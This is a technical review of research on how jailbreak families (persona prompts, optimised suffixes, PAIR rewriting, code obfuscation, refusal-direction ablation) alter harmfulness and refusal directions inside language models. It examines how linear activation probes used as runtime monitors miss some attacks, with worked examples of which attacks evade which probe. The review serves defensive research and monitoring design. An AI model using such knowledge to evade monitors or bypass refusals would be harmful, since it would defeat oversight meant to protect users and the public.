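# Different internal routes to the same harmful output, and how well activation probes detect them

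## Jailbreaks, hidden states and probes

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware or help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Different jailbreaks can produce the same harmful answer through different changes inside the model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked two signals inside Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model from Meta with freely downloadable weights. The harmfulness signal rises when the model represents a request as harmful, and the refusal signal rises when it is about to refuse. A persona prompt lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, while an attack that hid the request in program code lowered both.

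A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. Some developers now use probes as runtime monitors, which score exchanges while the model is in use and can block them or escalate them for closer inspection. The simplest probes measure a single quantity, so if two attacks produce the same harmful answer through different internal changes, one such probe may not detect both.

### Safety training and the attacks on it

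A chat model is first trained to predict text. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples and feedback, then rewards it for answering ordinary requests helpfully and refusing harmful ones. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* says that the resulting model usually decides from the prompt alone whether to comply fully or refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead penalised unsafe output and rewarded whatever help remained within the safety limits, so a question about igniting fireworks may get general advice without the figures needed to do it. Most research on how refusal works inside a model uses smaller downloadable models that still refuse outright.

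*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) repeats the two standard reasons why refusal training fails. Some attacks exploit competing objectives, setting the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Others exploit mismatched generalisation. For example, the model learned to read Base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, from its original training text, but safety training contained few harmful requests in that form.

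An attack family is a group of jailbreaks built by the same method. The text an attacker puts around the harmful request is the wrapper. The main families are these:

- Persona framing gives the model a role or a fictional scene in which refusal would be out of character.
- Prefix injection tells the model to begin its answer with words of agreement.
- Optimised suffixes are strings, often unreadable, that a search guided by the model's gradients appends to the request (GCG is the best-known method).
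- Evolved prompts, such as those of AutoDAN, come from an evolutionary search that keeps the text readable.
- Iterative rewriting uses a second language model to reword the request until the target complies (PAIR and TAP).
- Persuasion recasts the request as a reasonable appeal.
- Encoding hides the request in a cipher or in program code.
- Multilingual attacks translate it into a language that safety training covered thinly, such as Zulu.
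- Decomposition splits it into parts that look harmless singly.
- Multi-turn escalation starts innocently and approaches the harmful request over several messages.
- Weight changes remove refusal from the model itself, through fine-tuning or through abliteration, an edit after which the weights can no longer write along the direction that carries refusal.

Researchers have no agreed way to divide jailbreaks into families. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, separate prompt attacks that follow a hand-made strategy from those that an automatic search produces. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists seven families by mechanism, and Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, test detectors on twelve families. The choice of grouping affects any claim that a probe works on an "unseen" family. PAIR and TAP both use an attacking model that refines its wording, so a probe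 that transfers from one to the other has generalized much less than one that transfers from PAIR to ciphers.

### Layers, token positions and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector for each. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the usual account of what happens next. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions to it. Attention brings in information from the tokens up to that point, and a small feed-forward network (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. For token $i$ at layer $l$,

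$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), hidden states have 3,584 numbers in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 vectors that a probe might use.

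The subscript $1:i$ in the formula means that a token's state can depend only on itself and earlier tokens, so a state from the middle of a request cannot reflect how the request ends. Researchers classifying a prompt therefore tend to take states from its end. Chat software surrounds the user's text with template tokens that mark whose turn it is. Arditi and colleagues focus on the template tokens after the user's text, where the whole request is available and the model is about to produce its first word. Chua and colleagues use the last token of the user's text for harmfulness and a template token after it for refusal.

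### Two ways to obtain a direction

The older recipe needs only averages. Take a set of prompts $D_+$ with the property of interest, say harmful requests, and a contrasting set $D_-$ without it. Record the hidden state $h(x)$ of every prompt at one layer and one position, average within each set, subtract, and rescale the result to length one:

$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}, \qquad \mu_\pm = \frac{1}{|D_\pm|}\sum_{x \in D_\pm} h(x).$$

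A new prompt's score is the projection of its hidden state onto $v$, written $v \cdot h(x)$. Chua and colleagues computed their prompt-side directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each and computed a candidate direction for every combination of layer and template position. They then kept the candidate that worked best for controlling refusals. Erasing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's other behaviour had to change as little as possible.

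The formula for $v$ returns whatever differs on average between the two sets, whether or not that difference is about harm. If the harmful prompts happen to be longer or blunter, $v$ will also reflect length and bluntness. Tsatsos guards against this with XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, it pairs a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) with one about how to kill a person.

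The second recipe fits a classifier. A logistic-regression probe assigns each prompt a probability

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ a constant. With labels $y_i$ equal to 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_i \Big[ y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

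Here $w$ has the same role as $v$. The two vectors usually differ because the difference of means ignores how much the states vary around their means, while logistic regression can give less weight to a noisy coordinate. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$.

Studies compute $h(x)$ from different tokens. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) uses the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averages over the last eight. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) averages over every input token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) scores each token in turn so that the probe can act while the model is still generating its response.

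All of these linear probes share a geometrical limit. As Tsatsos states, movement perpendicular to $w$ does not change the score, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 are perpendicular to $w$. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a probe scores a state by its first coordinate and raises an alarm above 2, and that a plain harmful request sits at (4, 1). One attack gets the model to comply by shifting the state to (1, 1), which scores 1 and raises no alarm. Another gets the same compliance by shifting the state to (4, −3), which scores 4 and is still flagged. A probe on the second coordinate with a threshold of 0 would catch the first attack and miss the second. Only experiments can show whether real attacks behave like these two, but a probe that reads a single direction offers no protection in principle against an attack that moves the state back along that direction.

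### What a monitor is asked to detect

"Jailbreak detection" can mean at least three things, and *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives each its own variable. $H$ is 1 if the underlying request is harmful, $W$ is 1 if a jailbreak wrapper surrounds it, and $Y_m$ is 1 if model $m$ produces a harmful answer.

| Exchange | $H$: harmful request | $W$: attack present | $Y_m$: harmful answer |
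|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request, refused | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain harmful request, answered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrapped harmful request, refused | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrapped harmful request, answered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper, answered | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Perfect detectors of attacks, harmful requests and harmful answers can flag very different numbers of prompts. Luo and colleagues put 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals into jailbreak wrappers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 27 of the 100 harmful goals when they were wrapped and to 5 when they were not. On the 200 wrapped prompts, a perfect detector of attacks would flag all 200, a perfect detector of harmful requests would flag the 100 harmful ones, and a perfect detector of harmful answers would flag only 27 of those 100.

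The first two variables are properties of the prompt. The third also depends on the model, how it samples its words and who judges the answer. It has no value until the answer exists, so a probe on the prompt can at best predict it. Kirch and colleagues trained their probes to make this prediction, using 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods, each labelled as a success or failure. Tsatsos trains on the harmfulness of the request. Cunningham and colleagues label the question and answer together, because some attacks make the model use metaphors or substitute words that look innocent to a classifier given only the answer. Kramár and colleagues monitor inputs only.

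Developers of text classifiers already separate these tasks. *WildGuard* (2024) treats harm in the prompt, harm in the response and refusal as three tasks, and *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) adds attack strategy as a fourth. The GLiGuard classifier can label a prompt unsafe whenever it detects an attack strategy, but the paper's headline results use a rule that ignores the strategy label, because that rule gave the best average accuracy score. A jailbreak wrapper is evidence of bad intent, but the request inside it still needs to be judged separately.

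### From a score to an alarm, and how to grade it

A score becomes an alarm when it passes a threshold. The usual way to set one, which Tehabsim and colleagues write out, starts from a set $C$ of benign prompts and a budget $\alpha$ for false alarms:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big), \qquad \text{alarm if } s(x) > \tau_\alpha.$$

$Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the quantile below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the benign scores fall. With $\alpha = 0.01$, only one benign prompt in a hundred scores above the threshold. The sigmoid in the logistic probe does not change which prompts exceed the threshold, because it preserves the order of scores.

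At that threshold, the detector's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs it flags. If the detector targets harmful requests or harmful answers instead of attacks, the TPR is the share of those it flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as one half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

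Suppose a probe scores ten benign prompts and five attacks. Nine of the benign prompts score 0.5 or less, and the tenth, perhaps a chemistry student's question, scores 0.95. The attacks score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.97. The top attack outscores all ten benign prompts and the other four attacks outscore nine each, so the attack scores higher in 46 of the 50 possible pairs of an attack and a benign prompt, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the probe flags scores above 0.55, it catches every attack (TPR 100%) and flags one benign prompt in ten (FPR 10%). If the operator will not accept that false alarm and raises the threshold to 0.95, the FPR falls to zero and the TPR to 20%, while the AUROC stays at 0.92.

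Something similar happens with real probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes for detecting conversations in which a great deal could go wrong, a broader target than jailbreaks. One probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but on the test data the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%.

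Even an FPR of 1% can produce more false alarms than correct ones when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 exchanges are attacks, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

### Why developers want probes

The obvious alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. Kramár and colleagues note that this can double the computation per request if the judge is as capable as the model it watches. A probe needs no second model because it uses hidden states that the monitored model has already computed. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, while a linear probe on one of its 4,096-number states performs about 8,000. McKenzie and colleagues likewise put the saving over language-model monitors at six orders of magnitude. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026)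 compared four probes on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two text monitors and found competitive detection with much less added computation. These savings apply only when the probe uses the states of the model that is answering, because a probe on another model would require a full extra pass through that model.

Probes also take little work to make. A few hundred labelled prompts can be enough, and a developer may not have to train new probes for each release. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later versions, some fine-tuned for chat and some for step-by-step reasoning. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03.

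Probes are worth using over a classifier that counts words or letter sequences only if the hidden states hold information beyond the words of the prompt, because such a classifier also takes little compute and needs no access to the model. On XSTest, where the alarming words occur in both classes, Tsatsos's probes beat the best such classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On a second set of 2,474 prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20.

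## Refusal and harmfulness as directions in the model

### Removing and adding one direction

The idea that a single direction governs refusal comes mainly from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion weights. For each model they chose one vector $r$, a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts, and tested it with two interventions. Removing the direction subtracts from each hidden state $h$ its component along $\hat r$, which is $r$ rescaled to length one:

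$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

For example, if $\hat r = (1, 0)$, the state (4, 1) becomes (0, 1). They did this at every layer and every token so that no part of the model could use the direction. Adding the direction means replacing $h$ with $h + r$ at one layer, which moves a harmless prompt's state towards the harmful average.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

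Removing the refusal direction did not always make a model answer harmful requests. Llama-2 models have a default system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that contains safety guidelines. After the direction was removed through an equivalent edit to the weights, the 70-billion-weight model gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of 159 requests with that prompt, compared with 62.9% without it. Qwen models, whose default prompt is minimal, gave similar results with and without it.

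Arditi and colleagues also tested how a suffix optimised to defeat refusal affects the refusal direction. They ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B with no suffix, with the optimised suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. With the random suffixes, the model's internal states stayed well aligned with the refusal direction. The optimised suffix cut the alignment to about the level of harmless prompts. The eight attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention step) that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the instruction, but with the optimised suffix they attended to the suffix instead. The experiment tested only one optimised suffix on one small model, so other attacks may work differently.

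They named the "refusal direction" for its effect when added or removed, and allowed that it might represent harm or danger. The yoga answer fits either interpretation. There was already a hint that refusal and harmfulness might be separate, because Zou and colleagues had earlier found a representation of harmfulness that optimised suffixes barely changed, whereas one such suffix sharply reduced activation along the refusal direction.

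### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal. They started from the finding that chat models refuse much less often when the template tokens after the user's text are missing. This suggests that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. They therefore compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the full prompt, including the template.

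At each position they computed two reference clusters, one of harmful instructions that the model refused and one of harmless instructions that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful instructions that the model had answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless instructions that it had refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last template token this reversed, so the answered harmful instructions were closer to the harmless cluster and the refused harmless ones were closer to the harmful cluster. Of the neighbouring tokens they checked, the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake were grouped by harmfulness in every model.

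*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that clustering alone cannot establish this separation. The later token might still represent harmfulness, with the model misjudging the prompts that it wrongly refuses or answers. Ordinary steering doesn't establish the separation either, because adding either the harmfulness direction from the instruction token or the refusal direction from the template token makes the model refuse harmless requests, even though the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular).

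Zhao and colleagues gave the model a prompt that describes what a user wants to do, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. When the request is harmful, recognising the harm calls for "Certainly", but producing words of refusal calls for "No".

| User wants to make | Unsteered answer | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
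| a cake | No | added: Certainly | added: No |
| a bomb | Certainly | subtracted: No | added: No |

The bomb row is more informative. Adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which is false as an assessment of the request but typical as the opening of a refusal. If that direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The harmfulness direction changed the answer as a change of assessment would. The test uses one-word answers, so it shows each direction's main effect on the start of a reply and cannot rule out that the refusal direction also carries some information about harm.

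Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by whether its state at the instruction token is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On persuasion attacks that had succeeded against Qwen2, they report 75% accuracy, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. Every prompt in that test was an attack, so these accuracies are true-positive rates. Latent Guard also kept working after fine-tuning taught the model to accept harmful instructions. But the harmfulness direction varied more across categories of risk than the refusal direction did, so a direction computed from one kind of harm may work poorly for another.

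The distance between the two directions also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found them most alike around layer 12 of 32 and close to perpendicular by layer 27. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, agree about the late layers of that model but report a cosine near −0.9 in the early ones. The disagreement may come partly from how they define the directions. They first identify attention heads needed for refusal and switch them off. The harmfulness direction separates harmful from benign prompts with those heads off, and the refusal direction captures what the heads add for harmful prompts beyond what they add for benign ones. In terms of average states, it is roughly

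$$v_R \propto \big(h_{\text{harm}}^{\text{on}} - h_{\text{harm}}^{\text{off}}\big) - \big(h_{\text{benign}}^{\text{on}} - h_{\text{benign}}^{\text{off}}\big) = \big(h_{\text{harm}}^{\text{on}} - h_{\text{benign}}^{\text{on}}\big) - \big(h_{\text{harm}}^{\text{off}} - h_{\text{benign}}^{\text{off}}\big).$$

The last bracket, which is subtracted, is the difference that defines the harmfulness direction. The subtraction could therefore account for some of the early opposition.

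The steering tests by Wu and colleagues depend less on this geometry. In one test, they wrote 100 prompts that could be read as innocent or sinister, such as a request for ways to silence someone, and strengthened the harmfulness direction. In another, they added the refusal direction to benign instructions that the models had not refused before, taken from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests.

| Model | Ambiguous prompts taken as harmful, harmfulness raised | Share of those that it refused | Benign prompts that it refused, refusal added |
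|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% | 18% |

Llama showed the clearest separation between harmfulness and refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made it adopt the sinister interpretation, but it usually kept writing and added a warning. Strengthening the refusal direction alone made it refuse almost everything. In Mistral and Qwen, strengthening the harmfulness direction nearly always led to refusal. In a further test with the refusal heads switched off, multiplying the harmfulness direction by up to 20 made the output more toxic and produced no refusals. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that harm recognition and refusal are independent systems. That would be an overstatement for Mistral and Qwen. All three models fit the more modest interpretation that recognizing harm normally triggers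 refusal through particular heads, but that this connection can fail.

### Several directions for refusal itself

Even if harmfulness and refusal are separate, refusal itself could still have a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* by searching for directions with gradient descent instead of averaging over prompts. Their search rewards a vector when adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, when removing it makes the model answer harmful ones, and when removing it leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged.

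They then searched for whole regions of such vectors. Given $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length one, the cone they span is the set of all mixtures with non-negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

With $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane, including its edges. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (1, −1). The cone is a concept cone for refusal if every direction in it works as a refusal direction by itself. Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They tested 256 directions sampled from each cone. The weakest of these directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller models, so five is the most dimensions the search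 could find.

A cone of refusal directions does not by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms, because two perpendicular directions in an early layer could both feed the same later signal. One test found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference-of-means direction and removed each in turn. The subtraction itself does not change a perpendicular component, but removing either direction still weakened the other in later layers, because those layers had mixed the two.

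This led them to a stricter condition, representational independence. Write $h^{(l)}$ for a state at layer $l$ in a normal run and $h^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ for the same state when direction $\mu$ has been absent from every layer so far. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos\big(h^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(h^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\big).$$

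Removing either direction leaves the other as strongly expressed as before. This holds approximately in practice, because the search enforces it by penalising any change at the last token.

Several directions met the condition and still controlled refusal, each less effectively than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, each additional direction removed produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more produced more than removing the usual refusal direction. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers gave no such gain. Prompts can also weaken at least one of the independent directions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to do this and got harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as when they removed the direction. This does not show whether ordinary attacks, which are not optimised to weaken the direction, use the same route.

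*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions for different kinds of refusal. It uses 11 sets of prompts, including crime, hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information.

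Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect on whether Gemma refused. On a test set half harmful and half benign, it refused at least 92% of the prompts in each half, whichever direction was added. The style of the refusals varied more. One direction produced remarks about not being human, another brief expressions of confusion, and another legal warnings. But the steering was strong enough to make Gemma refuse nearly everything, which would hide moderate differences between the directions. Refusal rates varied more for Llama and Qwen at the steering strengths chosen for them, and Qwen's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell as low as 50% with the direction for incomplete requests.

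Removing directions showed the differences between them more clearly. The table gives the share of originally refused prompts that the models answered after Joad and colleagues removed one direction.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
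| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The bottom row complicates the paper's title, because a direction computed from all the categories together is still one direction, and removing it ended most refusals in all three models. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Some features were active for many kinds of refusal and others for only one or two. A direction from a single category mixes both kinds of feature, and averaging over categories would tend to keep the shared ones.

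### The best case for one control point

A weaker version of the single-direction view is still consistent with these results. In this version, many features may contribute to refusal, possibly including harmfulness, but they mostly act through one dominant component by the time the model begins its reply. The cones and the 11 category directions would then describe the inputs to that component.

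Two studies of attacks support it. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues attacked three models with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates. For the attacks that succeeded, they averaged the change in hidden state from the plain request to the attacked version. With all four methods, this average change pointed against the refusal direction much more strongly than it would against a random direction. When they reset the component along the refusal direction to its average for plain harmful requests and left the attack's other changes in place, the attacks largely stopped working.

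Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to six attack methods. All six suppressed the refusal direction in most cases, by up to 83%. In four models, removing that direction alone caused a sharp rise in harmful answers. They accept that models have other refusal features but argue that these don't work as a backup. They also showed that training can create a backup. They repeatedly removed the known refusal directions and trained the model to refuse without them, which cut the average success rate of the six attacks to 1.6%. Models' dependence on a single refusal direction is therefore a result of how developers usually train them, and different training can avoid it.

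The resetting experiment is limited evidence that attacks work by lowering the refusal direction. Adding this direction makes a model refuse even to discuss yoga, so restoring it would probably block an attack that had worked some other way. The measured shifts are better evidence that attacks lower the direction, but they are averages. Chua and colleagues found that PAIR left the refusal signal raised in Llama-3.1-8B and lowered the harmfulness signal, which conflicts with the results for PAIR in both other studies. The studies used different models, layers and tokens, and no experiment has yet shown which of these differences explains the conflict.

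The representationally independent directions are harder to reconcile with the single-direction view. Removing one of them reduces refusal but leaves the usual direction about as strong as before, so the removal cannot be working by weakening the usual direction. A defender of the single-direction view can reply that these are minor controls, since in Gemma 2 2B it took four together to have a larger effect than the usual one. I think that is fair, but it still means that the usual direction is the main control on refusal rather than the only one.

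### Why control does not imply detection

An experiment that removes a direction shows that the model complies without it. A monitor needs a different claim, closer to the converse, that neither implies the first nor follows from it. When the model complies with a harmful request, the activation along that direction must differ from what it is on ordinary traffic.

A small invented model illustrates the gap. Let $H$ be the strength of the harmfulness signal and $C$ the pressure to comply from the surrounding text. A later layer computes $R = H - C$, and the model refuses when $R$ exceeds 2.

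| Prompt | $H$ | $C$ | $R$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 0 | 0 | 0 | answer |
| Plain harmful request | 4 | 0 | 4 | refusal |
| Harmful request with pressure to comply | 4 | 4 | 0 | answer |
| Harmful request in disguise | 0 | 0 | 0 | answer |

The single-direction view is exactly true here. Setting $R$ to zero makes the model answer everything, raising it makes the model refuse everything, and both attacks succeed with a low $R$. But one attack reaches a low $R$ by adding pressure, and the other by preventing the model from recognizing the harm. A probe on $H$ that raises an alarm above 2 catches the pressured request and misses the disguised one. A probe on $R$ misses both because their $R$ values look like the harmless question's, and it flags only the prompt the model would have refused anyway.

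This difficulty applies to any model that refuses exactly when $R$ is above some threshold $\theta$. Every successful attack then has $R$ at or below $\theta$, as does every harmless prompt that gets an answer. A monitor that flags only prompts above $\theta$ therefore misses every successful attack. A lower alarm threshold helps only if successful attacks tend to fall just below $\theta$ and harmless prompts well below it. This may be the case, because an attack only needs to bring $R$ down to $\theta$, not to the harmless average. Some signal remains even after the 83% reduction that Coalson and Hong measured, but its usefulness for detection depends on how widely $R$ varies among harmless prompts, which experiments on removing the direction do not measure.

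The more completely a direction controls refusal, the less a probe on it helps detect attacks that have already bypassed refusal. A refusal probe is more useful in the exceptions to the single-direction view. If an attack works through an independent direction and leaves activation along the usual one high, the probe can flag a request that the model is about to answer.

A direction can also be good for detecting harm without controlling refusal. When the refusal heads were switched off, the harmfulness direction could no longer make the model refuse, but a probe could still have read it. Latent Guard depends on a similar separation, since it checks for harm at a token before the one where refusal forms. It can miss attacks that keep the model from representing the request as harmful.

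This affects how a developer should choose the vector. Arditi and colleagues selected theirs for its power to start and stop refusals, which is the right criterion for an intervention. For a monitor, a developer should choose the vector that best separates attacks from harmless prompts at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The choice of training prompts also matters, because researchers compute a "refusal direction" in several ways. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless prompts, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. If harmful requests appear on both sides of the second comparison, some of the harmfulness signal cancels out. The resulting vector may describe refusal more accurately and, for that reason, be worse at detecting harmful requests that the model failed to refuse.

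## How different prompt attacks produce compliance

The weakness of single-direction probes matters in practice only if real attacks move the harmfulness and refusal signals in different ways. Chua and colleagues tested this with one attack from each of three families: the persona prompt DAN ("do anything now"), the rewriting method PAIR, and CodeAttack, which uses program code. For prompts that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, they measured both signals at layer 27, before the model began its response.

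| Input | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | high | high |
| Persona framing (DAN) | high | suppressed |
| Semantic rewriting (PAIR) | negative | high |
| Code obfuscation (CodeAttack) | about as low as for benign prompts | about as low as for benign prompts |
| Benign prompt | low | low |

Two of these patterns fit the standard explanations of why refusal training fails. DAN looks like a case of competing objectives, because the model represents the request as harmful. CodeAttack looks like a case of mismatched generalisation, because the model does not seem to represent the harm. PAIR is harder to explain, because the model seems about to refuse a request that it represents as harmless, but then answers it.

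### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Each prompt has a harmfulness score and a refusal score, and a probe on either score raises an alarm when that score is above 2.

| Prompt | Harmfulness | Refusal | Harmfulness probe | Refusal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 4 | 4 | alarm | alarm |
| Persona framing | 4 | 0.5 | alarm | miss |
| Semantic rewriting | −1 | 3 | miss | alarm |
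| Code obfuscation | 0.5 | 0.5 | miss | miss |
| Benign question | 0 | 0 | no alarm | no alarm |

Both probes detect the direct request. Among the attacks, the harmfulness probe detects only the persona attack and the refusal probe detects only the rewritten request, so neither detects the code attack.

Lowering the harmfulness threshold to 0.4 would catch the code attack, but it would also flag many more benign prompts. If the harmfulness scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 2% of them exceed a threshold of 2, and about 34% exceed 0.4.

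### How secure the three patterns are

The choice of layer could have exaggerated the differences. If two directions are nearly parallel, an attack cannot lower one signal much without lowering the other, so the patterns can appear only at layers where the directions have separated, such as layer 27. Chua and colleagues therefore also report the signals across the whole network. The harmfulness results, at least, do not depend on a single layer. DAN prompts activate the harmfulness direction from layer 12 to layer 28, PAIR prompts score negative on it at nearly every layer, and CodeAttack prompts stay near zero throughout.

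PAIR's harmfulness score is most negative in the last few layers and in layers 0 to 4. The model has done little processing of the request's meaning in those early layers, so the strong effect there may reflect wording. Chua and colleagues computed the direction from AdvBench, a set of mostly short and blunt harmful commands, and UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversational requests. PAIR's rewrites read more like the UltraChat requests. Chua and colleagues think the model takes the rewrites for educational or safety-minded questions, which is also possible. Testing with harmful and harmless prompts matched in style would help separate these explanations.

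The patterns are also less clear in the second model, Qwen-2.5-7B. CodeAttack again overlaps with benign prompts, but DAN and PAIR both have moderate to high scores on both axes, with DAN closer to plain harmful requests. PAIR's position is hard to reconcile with the layer profiles, which show its harmfulness score as negative in Qwen too. The two plots use different measures of projection, which may explain some of the mismatch. The contrast between DAN and PAIR therefore appears mainly in Llama, while CodeAttack resembles benign prompts in both models.

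The comparison also uses only one attack from each family. A different persona prompt might lower the harmfulness signal, and a different cipher might leave it high. The comparison includes only successful prompts, so it cannot show whether failed attempts by the same method differ inside the model.

Chua and colleagues say in their list of contributions that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. Their result for PAIR on Llama contradicts this, because the model answers PAIR's prompts despite a high refusal signal. Something else must overcome that signal.

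### Refusal outweighed by a push to comply

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, a study later published as *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues), looked at individual attention heads in five Llama and Vicuna models under seven attacks. They scored each component $c$ by how far its output $F_c(x)$ favours a word of refusal over a word of agreement:

$$s_c(x) = F_c(x)\cdot u_{\text{Sorry}} - F_c(x)\cdot u_{\text{Sure}},$$

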